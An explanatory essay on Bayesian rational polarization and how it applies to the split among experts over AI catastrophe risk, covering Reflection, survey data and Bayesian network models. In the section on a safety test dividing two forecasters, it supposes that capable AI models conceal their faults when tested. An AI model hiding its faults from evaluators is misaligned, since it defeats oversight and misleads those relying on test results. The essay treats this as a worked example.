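# Rational polarization and the split among experts over AI catastrophe risk

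## What polarization means and what Bayesian updating requires

Rational polarization occurs when people who handle evidence properly still disagree, or disagree more, after seeing the same evidence. The dispute over AI risk may be an example. Researchers and forecasters who have read much the same material put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe anywhere from well under 1% to well over 50%. Some of them may be reasoning badly, but people may also be able to reason well from the same evidence and still disagree. Most of the formal work on this possibility comes from Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how strongly to believe things and how evidence should change that strength.

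### Credences and likelihood ratios

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a doctor is 60% confident that a patient has Disease 1 and 40% confident that it is Disease 2. These are her priors, the credences she holds before seeing the next piece of evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of a test that comes out positive for 90% of patients with Disease 1 and 10% of patients with Disease 2. The doctor runs this test, and the result is positive.

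Bayesians hold that she should condition on the result, which means dropping every possibility it excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. Of 100 patients like this one, 60 have Disease 1, and 54 of those test positive; 40 have Disease 2, and 4 of those test positive. So her new credence in Disease 1, called her posterior, is 54 out of 58, or about 93%.

The same sum is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

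posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Her prior odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 9 gives 13.5, and odds of 13.5 to 1 are again about 93%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a credence p is the logarithm of p/(1−p), and a piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log odds, whatever the starting credence. In base 10, credences of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% have log odds of about −3, −2, −0.95 and 0. Log odds are useful for AI catastrophe risk because many of the estimates are small. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a change of only 0.9 percentage points, but it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, slightly stronger than the evidence that takes someone from 10% to 50%.

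### Five things people call polarization

Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, counted nine different phenomena that go by the name, and did not claim that the list was complete. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, blames differing definitions for most of the apparent conflict between published results on whether Bayesians can polarize. For the split over AI risk, five uses of the word need keeping apart:

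- Lasting disagreement. Two people still hold different credences after a lot of shared evidence. Neither need have moved away from the other.
- Divergence. The same evidence leaves their credences further apart than before.
- Contrary updating. This is divergence in which one person's credence rises and the other's falls. (Jern and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, so that it also covers two people who move towards each other.)
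- Clustering. A population's credences form two peaks with few people in between; statisticians call such a distribution bimodal.
- Predictable polarization. A person's own opinion shifts in a direction that she could have foreseen.

Clustering describes how a population's opinions are grouped at one moment, and it is easy to confuse with how widely they range. Bramson and colleagues distinguish spread, the distance between the highest and lowest opinion, from dispersion, the typical distance from the average. A hundred forecasters whose estimates are scattered evenly from 1% to 60% have the same spread as a hundred of whom half say 1% and half say 60%, but only the second group has two camps. The spread would also be the same if one forecaster said 60% and all the others said 1%.

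Snapshots of a population also reveal little about how individuals reached their views. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, open with polls taken before and after the 2018 Senate testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court nominee whom she accused of assault. The share of Americans unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%, while belief in Ford rose from 32% to 45% and belief in Kavanaugh from 26% to 33%. They take the episode to show shared evidence pushing people apart. This is a natural reading, but the same totals could come from undecided people settling on the side they already slightly favored, or from many people switching sides in both directions. Data on AI risk that consist of one estimate per person have the same limitation.

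### When two people agree about what the evidence shows

A second doctor thinks Disease 1 is less likely, at 40%, but accepts the same figures for the test. His odds go from 2/3 to 6, and his credence from 40% to about 86%. Both doctors have become more confident in Disease 1. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises any credence strictly between 0 and 1, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The prior affects where a person's credence ends up, but not which way it moves. So two people who agree on the likelihood ratio cannot update in opposite directions.

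Two forecasters who agree about the strength of every finding can still diverge, at least in percentage points. Suppose they start at 0.1% and 50% on some claim and then see a run of independent findings, each nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Findings seen | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 49.9 |
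| 1 | 0.9% | 90% | 89.1 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 98.8% | 91.3 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 99.9% | 57.7 |
| 4 | 86.8% | 99.98% | 13.2 |
| 5 | 98.3% | 99.998% | 1.7 |

The gap between their probabilities nearly doubles before it closes. In log odds it stays at 3 throughout, because each finding adds the same amount to both. Someone who compared the two after the second finding would see a larger disagreement than at the start and might suspect one of them of bias, even though they differ only in where they started.

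The table also shows why many people expect shared evidence to bring agreement eventually. Freeborn and colleagues call this expectation the "optimistic thesis", following Nielsen and Stewart, and trace it to a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the result is that, under some starting conditions, two coherent people must be *certain that* their credences will merge as shared evidence accumulates indefinitely. Their certainty does not guarantee that this will happen, and it may take too long to help anyone. A forecaster who wants to know about the next twenty years has only a finite amount of evidence, and may still be at the stage shown in row two.

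Two people can therefore update in opposite directions only if they differ in something besides their prior in the disputed claim. In an example from Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith has white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones has white, so he concludes that Jones is stronger. Suppose the stronger player is ahead in 70% of such positions. Alice's likelihood ratio for "Smith is stronger" is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and Bob's is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If both began at 50%, she goes to 70% and he goes to 30%. Both reason correctly, although at most one of them is right about who has white.

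The difference can be subtler than a disagreement over who is playing white. Danenberg's main example has two people with views on two issues, say economic policy and immigration policy, where the best policy on each could be liberal or conservative. The first person gives probability 3/8 to both being liberal, 1/8 to both being conservative and 1/4 to each mixed case, so she is 62.5% confident of the liberal answer on either issue. The second person swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8, so he is 37.5% confident of it. Both then learn only that the mixed cases are false. Her confidence in the liberal answer on each issue rises to 75%, and his falls to 25%.

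This is consistent with the rule, which concerns the likelihood ratio for the claim in dispute. The two agree on how probable the evidence is in each of the four complete situations. But to get the ratio for "the liberal answer is right on economics", each person must average over what might be true of immigration, and they weight that average by different priors. Her ratio is 1.8 and his is about 0.56. So people can agree on how probable the evidence is in every detailed scenario and still disagree about whether it supports the claim. Danenberg notes that an earlier result by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff rules out updating in opposite directions when the dispute concerns a single ordered quantity and no second issue is involved.

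### Reflection

Predictable polarization concerns one person's own future beliefs, where the standard theory is stricter than it is for the two-person cases discussed so far. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* states the constraint, known as Reflection or the martingale property: a person's prior rational credence in a claim q must equal her rational estimate of her updated rational credence in it. In symbols, P(q) = E[P̃(q)], where P is the credence now, P̃ is the credence after the update, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she now thinks each is.

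Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives the example of a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads 70% of the time. You are 50% confident of each, so your credence that the next toss will land heads is 60%, halfway between 50% and 70%. If it lands heads, your credence that the coin is fair drops to 41.7%; if it lands tails, it rises to 62.5%. Your expected credence after the toss is therefore 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 50%, the same as your credence before it.

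A fall is more likely than a rise here, which Reflection allows because the rise would be larger. Someone with a credence of 5% who is about to learn the truth can be 95% sure that her credence will drop to zero, but she cannot expect it to drop on average. The same constraint limits how confidently a person can foresee a large shift. For example, someone now at 50% can give at most a 56% chance (0.5/0.9) to later being at 90% or higher.

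*Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives a simple example of why one should accept the constraint. Your credence is now 0.5, and you are about to run an experiment that will leave it at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Whatever the result, 0.3 is closer to your final credence than 0.5 is. If you endorse how you will update, it makes no sense to keep your credence at 0.5.

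The "if" matters because Reflection has counterexamples, several of which Briggs (2009) collects in *Distorted Reflection*. One is David Christensen's imaginary drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take the drug is no reason to believe now that you can fly. Similarly, a person eating spaghetti should not lower her credence that she is eating it just because she expects to have forgotten it in a year. Briggs restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will condition on true evidence. Stating Reflection in terms of the future *rational* credence resolves the drug case, but the forgetting case still requires Briggs's restriction.

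Reflection does not let people expect their own opinions to drift in a particular direction, but an onlooker who knows what evidence two people are about to receive may be able to predict that it will drive them apart. As Dorst points out, the two people do not know which evidence is coming, and the opposite finding would have moved them the other way. Standard Bayesian models can therefore produce a lot of divergence and contrary updating without letting anyone expect her own opinion to drift. Dorst thinks real opinions do drift in foreseeable ways, and argues that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure what the rational response to it is.

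### Three senses of "rational"

In the weakest sense, a person is rational if she is coherent, meaning that her credences obey the laws of probability and she changes them by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why coherence matters with someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its negation. She would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and is certain to get back only $100.

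A second sense concerns whether a change of opinion is expected to improve accuracy. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If you are 50% confident that the coin is fair, your expected error is 0.25, and watching the toss lowers it to about 0.24. If you instead drifted to 90% for no reason, your new credences (90% for, 10% against) could still obey every law of probability, but by your earlier credences your expected error would rise to 0.41. Dorst builds his account on this second sense. He counts an update as potentially rational when, by the earlier credences, the later ones are expected to be at least as accurate and to lead to decisions at least as good. In standard models, conditioning always passes this test, and Dorst claims that some updates that violate Reflection pass it too.

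Neither sense depends much on whether the priors were reasonable. A person calculates expected accuracy from her own credences, so even if her starting beliefs are absurd, she can correctly conclude that she should expect each update to bring her closer to the truth. On some coherent priors, seeing a hundred black ravens in a row gives no reason at all to expect the next one to be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians require more, typically that credence be spread evenly where there is no reason to favour one possibility, but what counts as even depends on how the possibilities are divided. If all you know about a square is that its sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long, an even spread over lengths makes the chance of a side under 2 centimetres one in three, while an even spread over areas makes it one in five. It is hard to believe that there is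 a more obvious way to divide the possible futures of AI than the possible sizes of a square.

A third sense of "rational" is starting from defensible priors. A model can show that people are rational in either of the other two senses without showing that their priors are defensible. Jern and colleagues, for example, let people differ in their priors about background facts and ask only whether they update properly from there. The two forecasters in the table pass every test of coherence and expected accuracy at every row, but those tests don't show whether 0.1% or 50% was a reasonable starting point.

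## Whether expert estimates of AI risk form two camps

In the largest recent survey of experts on AI risk, at least half of the researchers gave estimates between those of "doomers" and those of skeptics. If experts fell into these two camps, as people often describe them, their estimates should be bimodal, with one peak at low credences and another at high ones.

### AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing those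 from people it had invited by mistake.

In the general version of its question about the worst outcomes, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is, with no deadline, that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so at least half of the researchers gave an answer from 1% to 25%. Across all three versions, which drew 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers said 10% or more and 26% said 25% or more. These results don't fit well with one camp below 1% and another above 50%. There could still be a smaller second peak in the top quarter of answers, for instance at 50%, which some people choose when they mean that they have no idea.

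The 2023 survey gave similar results. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the same general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave high estimates, but those estimates could be spread along a long, thin tail rather than clustered around a second peak.

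The median doubled between the two surveys, while the mean rose by only about two points. Rounding may explain much of this difference. Most people answer with a round number such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) found that this share was between 38% and 51% in the 2023 survey, depending on how the question was worded.

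Nobody knows what the researchers who didn't reply would have said. The 2023 survey had a response rate of about 15% by AI Impacts' own count. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the people in each group who were most worried about AI (or most annoyed by the worry) could still have been more likely to answer. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on.

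Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both points seem right, but if respondents had different systems and dates in mind, some of the spread in their answers comes from how they read the question.

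### Forecasters and AI safety leaders

The results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, look more like two camps. The institute recruited experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Participants received background material and debated each other before giving final answers. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts.

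These medians differ by a factor of eight, which is small beside the differences within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. For superforecasters and domain experts together, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about 0.0001% and the 95th was 37%. A participant's group is therefore a rather poor predictor of their estimate.

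The highest typical estimates come from people who work on these risks. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees before the event for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. A quarter said 14% or less, a quarter said 50% or more, and all the answers were between 5% and 95%. The question did not mention AI, so respondents could have included nuclear war or a pandemic. Some distinguished sharply between the two outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

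This survey has the clearest hint of a second peak. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, and there was another cluster at 50% and above, including nine people at 70% or more. But "50% and above" covers a range five times as wide as "20% to 29%", so more people would fall in it even if they were thinly spread. Nine people out of 59 is also weak evidence of a separate camp.

### The 3% figure

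A headline on the website Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, seems to place nearly all researchers on one side. According to the article, Nature reported the figure in April 2026. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey sent to 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, the share who started the questionnaire. The final dataset has 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those invited, which is close to the 4% that AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives for the survey.

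O’Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a probability, and sorted 3,718 free-text answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers, behind categories including malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories.

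The headline is therefore wrong. The 3% is the share of people who named existential risk as their *greatest* worry, and someone who puts the risk at 10% can easily be more worried about misuse, which is already happening. The finding is compatible with the AI Impacts result that half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. It is evidence about priorities, so it can't show whether estimates of the risk have one peak or two. The gap between this 3% and the safety leaders' 25% isn't evidence of two camps either, because the first number is a proportion of people and the second is a probability.

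### How scales and bins create peaks

Even when everyone answers the same question in probabilities, the number of peaks can depend on how an analyst groups the answers. Suppose the natural log odds in a hypothetical population follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The log odds then have a single peak, at a credence of about 8%.

Now suppose a pollster offers four answers: below 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 90%, and above 90%. In log odds the boundaries are −4.6, −2.2 and 2.2. The first is 0.42 standard deviations below the mean, and 34% of a bell curve lies below that point, so 34% of the population would give the first answer. The second is 0.06 standard deviations above the mean, with 52% of the population below it, which leaves about 19% for the second answer. The same calculation gives 30% for the third answer and 17% for the fourth.

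A bar chart of these answers has one peak below 1% and another between 10% and 90%, although the population's true peak lies between them, in the 1% to 10% bin. That bin gets few people because it is only 2.4 units wide in log odds, while the 10% to 90% bin is 4.4 units wide. The lowest bin has no lower limit, so it includes everyone from 0.9% down to one in a trillion.

Equal bins don't settle the matter, because bins can be equal in percentage points or in log odds. The table shows the same population grouped in three ways.

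| Bins | Share of people in each bin, from lowest credence to highest (rounded) | Peaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four bins, divided at 1%, 10% and 90% | 34%, 19%, 30%, 17% | Two |
| Ten bins of 10 percentage points | 52%, 6%, 4%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 17% | Two, at the ends |
| Six bins, divided at equal steps in log odds (0.001%, 0.1%, 9%, 91%, 99.9%) | 4%, 15%, 33%, 32%, 14%, 3% | One |

The second row would show two peaks even with finer bins, because the probability scale squeezes everyone with extreme log odds into narrow strips next to 0% and 100%. Whether the estimates are bimodal therefore depends on the scale. Log odds seem the better choice for this dispute. On a chart in percentage points, forecasts of 0.3% and 0.0000001% appear at the same point, although it would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about three million to move one forecaster to the other's view.

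The invented population has far more extreme views than real AI researchers. In it, 17% of people give estimates above 90%, whereas only about 5% of researchers in the 2023 survey went above 70%. The invented population illustrates how false peaks can arise, but it is not a model of the survey data. The researchers' quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% imply a narrower distribution with a longer tail on the low side, at least in log odds.

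Estimates also depend on how people are asked to express a probability. In an experiment attached to the 2022 tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of about 1 in 30 million. Experts may be less easily swayed, but if two surveys used these different formats, people with the same opinions could appear to form two camps.

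### What a formal test would need

A histogram with two bumps is weak evidence of bimodality, since random samples from a one-peaked population are often bumpy. Analysts usually check with the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan introduced in 1985. They plot the cumulative curve of the answers, which shows the share of people at or below each value, and find the closest such curve that a one-peaked distribution could have. They then measure the largest gap between the two curves. If the gap is bigger than one-peaked samples of the same size would normally produce, they reject the hypothesis of a single peak.

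The result can depend on whether AI risk estimates are analyzed as probabilities or log odds, so the analyst should choose the scale before looking at the data. Answers of exactly 0% have no finite log odds. Replacing them with a tiny number, such as one in a quadrillion, puts several people's answers at the same extreme point, creating an artificial peak.

Rounding is a worse problem, because the dip test assumes that answers can take any value, while survey answers pile up at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. With well over a thousand answers, the test might reject a single peak only because people round their answers. Researchers could account for this by comparing the survey with simulated one-peaked populations that round in the same way. With only 59 respondents, however, the test would probably miss a second peak unless it were large and far from the first.

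Another approach is to fit the data with one bell curve, then with a mixture of two, and check whether the fit improves enough to justify the extra complexity. This can suggest two groups where there is only one, because two bell curves also fit a single lopsided hump better than one does. However, two equally large groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

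Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on any of these datasets. Kauk ran a formal test on the 2023 answers, but it compared how widely researchers' answers vary with how widely those of AI language models vary, which doesn't show how many peaks the answers have. The raw answers from the 2023 survey and the tournament are public, so running the test would not be difficult.

### Two groups by selection

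The choice of whom to ask can create two camps however the results are charted. If an organiser invited only people from the invented population whose estimates were below 1% or above 90%, the organiser would get two camps, one twice the size of the other. Recruiting people because they disagree is sensible if the aim is to find out why, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk recruited a group of skeptics and a group of concerned participants for this reason. But the gap between two such groups is not evidence that experts in general are divided in the same way.

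Journalists and debate organisers make similar choices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the published estimates of eleven well-known people, from above 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to below 0.01% for the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Seven of the eleven gave figures between 10% and 50%, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, but someone who wants a lively debate will invite Yampolskiy and LeCun. The eleven are also not all estimating the same thing. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

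Selection also happens unintentionally. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer among people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard fell in the 40% to 60% bin, on a question almost identical to one that gave a median of 5% among AI researchers. Harvard students in general do not seem especially alarmed. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. More likely, people already worried about the subject were more inclined to attend. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, acknowledges a similar bias in its recently published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. It found the interviewees through its own contacts, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,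 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that members of safety teams are over-represented.

The summit attendees are an extreme case, since few people would devote a career to a risk they put at one in a million. Their median of 25% partly reflects who enters the field, so one should be cautious about attributing it to what they have learned there. The superforecasters qualified by their record on other topics, so this bias affects them less.

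Still, selection and wording probably do not explain the whole difference between these two communities. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% for extinction from AI, while the summit attendees' median was 25% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. These questions were different and were asked more than three years apart, but it would be surprising if the gap vanished when both groups answered the same one. Even so, pooling their estimates would not necessarily produce two peaks. The medians are about 1.9 apart in base-10 log odds, so two groups of equal size with the same standard deviation would form separate peaks only if that standard deviation were below about 0.97. The summit attendees' estimates are within that limit, but the superforecasters' seem to be much more scattered.

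"Two camps" is thus a reasonable description of certain communities and of the people who argue in public, but not of AI researchers as a whole. Their estimates spread over several orders of magnitude, with no sign of a gap in the middle. The distribution could have a second peak, but this has not been demonstrated. Researchers could still cluster in what they believe about AI, as Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, even if their probability estimates do not cluster. A theory of the disagreement therefore mainly has to explain why people with access to similar evidence give such different estimates, and why some communities give much higher estimates than others.

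## Different background beliefs and opposite readings of shared evidence

Alice and Bob read the unfinished chess game in opposite ways because they disagreed about a background fact, who had white. Most background disagreements don't have this effect. If they had instead disagreed about how often Smith practises, they would have started with different opinions of him, but seeing the board would have moved both opinions in the same direction. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), Jern, Chang and Kemp worked out which kinds of background belief can reverse how someone reads the evidence, and they extended the analysis in their 2014 paper.

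### Which background beliefs can reverse a reading

Jern and colleagues draw each situation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The simplest network has an arrow from the disputed claim, H, to the data, D. They then add one background fact, V. Both people agree on the arrows and on the conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a positive test given Disease 1. The two people may differ only in their priors for the variables that no arrow points to.

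This setup is strict because it asks whether people who share a theory of how the evidence arises can still change their beliefs in opposite directions when they see it. It would not be surprising if people with different theories drew different conclusions.

Two people can't update in opposite directions if every path from those starting variables to the data runs through H. Once H is settled, their background beliefs make no difference to how probable the data are, so they have the same likelihood ratio and move the same way. For example, Smith's practice habits affect the position on the board only through his skill. Jern and colleagues show that this result holds for networks of any size. They conjecture that every other network allows contrary updating for some choice of probabilities, unless the data have no bearing on H.

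With a single background fact, there are seven ways to connect the three variables if nothing depends on the data. Three of the seven allow contrary updating:

- V is a separate cause of the data. Two managers see on Carol's résumé that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. If the directory is reputable, it lists 90% of qualified candidates and 10% of unqualified ones. If it is disreputable, mostly unqualified people mention it, and the figures are 10% and 50%. Managers who disagree about the directory will disagree about whether the entry counts for or against Carol.
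- V affects both H and the data. A detective who knows a case well already suspects a man, and notices a detail in his alibi that only the culprit would know. A newcomer takes the same alibi as a sign of innocence.
- V affects H and the data, which have no direct link to each other. Here V might be which of four candidates will win an election, H that the winner will be a Republican, and D a pair of polls.

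The election example shows how conflicting evidence can make both sides more confident. Alice gives the Republicans, Rogers and Rudolph, chances of 60% and 20%, and the Democrats, Davis and Daly, 10% each. Bob gives Daly 60%, Davis 20% and each Republican 10%. They agree that a poll names the eventual winner 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One poll names Rogers and another names Daly. Alice's credence in a Republican win rises from 80% to 85%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 15%. The polls support Rogers and Daly equally and make Rudolph and Davis unlikely. Alice had favored Rogers over Daly by six to one but Rudolph over Davis by only two to one, so she becomes more confident of a Republican win once the second pair is mostly ruled out.

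To find out how common such cases are, Jern and colleagues filled in these networks with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each simulation. Contrary updating occurred in between 9.6% and 23.3% of trials, except in one version of the third network, where V had only two possible values and contrary updating was impossible. The two people moved apart in half of these cases and toward each other in the other half. The simulations show that contrary updating doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. They are weak evidence of how often it happens among experts, because real disputes are not random draws and because the simulations counted any change in credence above a thousandth of a percentage point.

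The even division between moving apart and moving together follows from Reflection. Suppose a finding has only two possible results. If one result would raise a person's credence, the other must lower it. So if one result sends two people in opposite directions, the other reverses both movements. A network that allows opponents to move toward each other therefore also allows them to move apart, and vice versa, though psychologists have often treated only the first as a rational response to mixed evidence.

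*Belief polarization in agents with Bayesian Belief Networks*, a 2022 conference abstract, distinguishes two sources of polarization. One is the links between a person's own beliefs, and the other is the links between people, such as a tendency to trust those who already agree with you. Jern and colleagues analyze only the first, so their analysis applies even to two people who never speak.

### A safety test that divides two forecasters

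The résumé network also applies to AI. Suppose a new model is about to undergo safety tests. H is the claim that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and V is the claim that capable models conceal their faults when tested. Two forecasters, Ruth and Dan, regard H and V as independent and agree on how likely the model is to pass under each combination of H and V being true or false. The numbers are invented.

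| Chance that the model passes | Catastrophe eventually happens | No catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable models do not conceal faults | 30% | 80% |
| Capable models conceal faults | 90% | 60% |

If models don't conceal faults, the tests work roughly as intended. In a world heading for catastrophe, models probably have serious faults, so most of them fail. If models do conceal faults, testers in a world heading for catastrophe probably miss the concealment, so nearly every model passes. In a world that avoids catastrophe, testers are more likely to catch some of the models that conceal faults.

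Ruth is 40% confident of catastrophe and 90% confident that capable models conceal faults. To find her likelihood ratio for a pass, she averages over whether such models conceal faults (V). If catastrophe is coming, she expects a pass with probability 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. If it isn't, she expects one with probability 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62%. The ratio is 84/62, or about 1.35, so a pass makes her more worried. Dan is 5% confident of catastrophe and 10% confident of concealment. The same averaging gives him 36% and 78%, a ratio of about 0.46, so a pass reassures him.

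| | Before the test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's credence in catastrophe | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Dan's credence in catastrophe | 5% | 2.4% | 13% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 35 | 45 | 9 |

If the model had failed the test, Ruth's and Dan's views would have moved much closer together. Ruth would have taken the failure as a sign that testers can catch dangerous models, while Dan would have taken it as a sign that there are dangerous models to catch. Anyone who saw only their reactions to the pass might wrongly conclude that each was defending a settled opinion.

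Ruth and Dan could have predicted that they would probably diverge. Ruth gives the model a 71% chance of passing, and Dan 76%. Neither violates Reflection, because Ruth, for example, expects that her credence will probably rise a little but could, with lower probability, fall a lot.

Their opposite readings also don't depend on how worried they were to begin with. Under these numbers, a pass is evidence of catastrophe for anyone more than 62.5% confident of concealment and evidence against it for anyone less confident. Someone who started with Ruth's 40% estimate of the risk but shared Dan's view of concealment would fall to about 24% after a pass. If forecasters' reactions to a real test depended on their estimates of the risk and not on their views about concealment, this model would be the wrong explanation of their dispute.

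Ruth would also be irrational if she became more worried whatever the result. Jern and colleagues call this "inevitable belief reinforcement" and compare it to a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can justify it. Someone may be right that a pass shows models are deceptive and that a failure shows they are dangerous, but cannot rationally treat both results as raising the probability of catastrophe.

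Shared evidence can make people disagree about a claim they had agreed on, if their background beliefs differ. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which one person gives a claim G a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. Both are about to watch a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with G. G and the coin "match" if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if G is false and it lands tails. Before the toss, both people give a match a probability of 50%. If the coin lands heads, there is a match only if G is true, so they move to 10% and 90%. If it lands tails, there is a match only if G is false, so they move to 90% and 10%. Both can be sure in advance that the toss will leave them 80 points apart, although neither can predict which way they will move.

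The example is artificial, but it shows that people can agree on a question now and still disagree about how to read the next piece of evidence. Nielsen and Stewart also point out that learning several findings is equivalent to learning their conjunction. Everything two experts have both read can therefore count as a single piece of evidence, and its likelihood ratio can be above 1 for one expert and below 1 for the other.

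### A network fitted to beliefs about climate change

Ruth and Dan's background beliefs are stipulated, but Cook and Lewandowsky, in *Rational Irrationality* (2016), tried to estimate such beliefs from an experiment on climate change. Their hypothesis H is that humans are causing global warming, and the evidence is that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree with H. The network also includes a person's worldview, measured by support for free markets, and their trust in climate scientists. Worldview affects both trust and belief in H. Whether a person expects to find a consensus depends on H and on trust.

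The key number is the probability of a consensus if human-caused warming is false and climate scientists are untrustworthy. Someone who thinks scientists are conspiring, or copying each other, would expect a consensus even then. Before fitting the network, Cook and Lewandowsky illustrate it by setting this probability at 50%, compared with only 10% if the scientists are untrustworthy but warming is real. In their illustration, learning of the consensus lowers a firm free-market supporter's belief in human-caused warming from 10% to about 4%, and raises a firm free-market opponent's from 90% to about 98%.

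The experiment had 325 participants in the United States and 400 in Australia. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Among Australians, the message raised acceptance of human-caused warming most among free-market supporters. In the United States, strong free-market supporters who read the message accepted human-caused warming less than those who didn't. In the fitted network, this drop results from active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of American conservatives.

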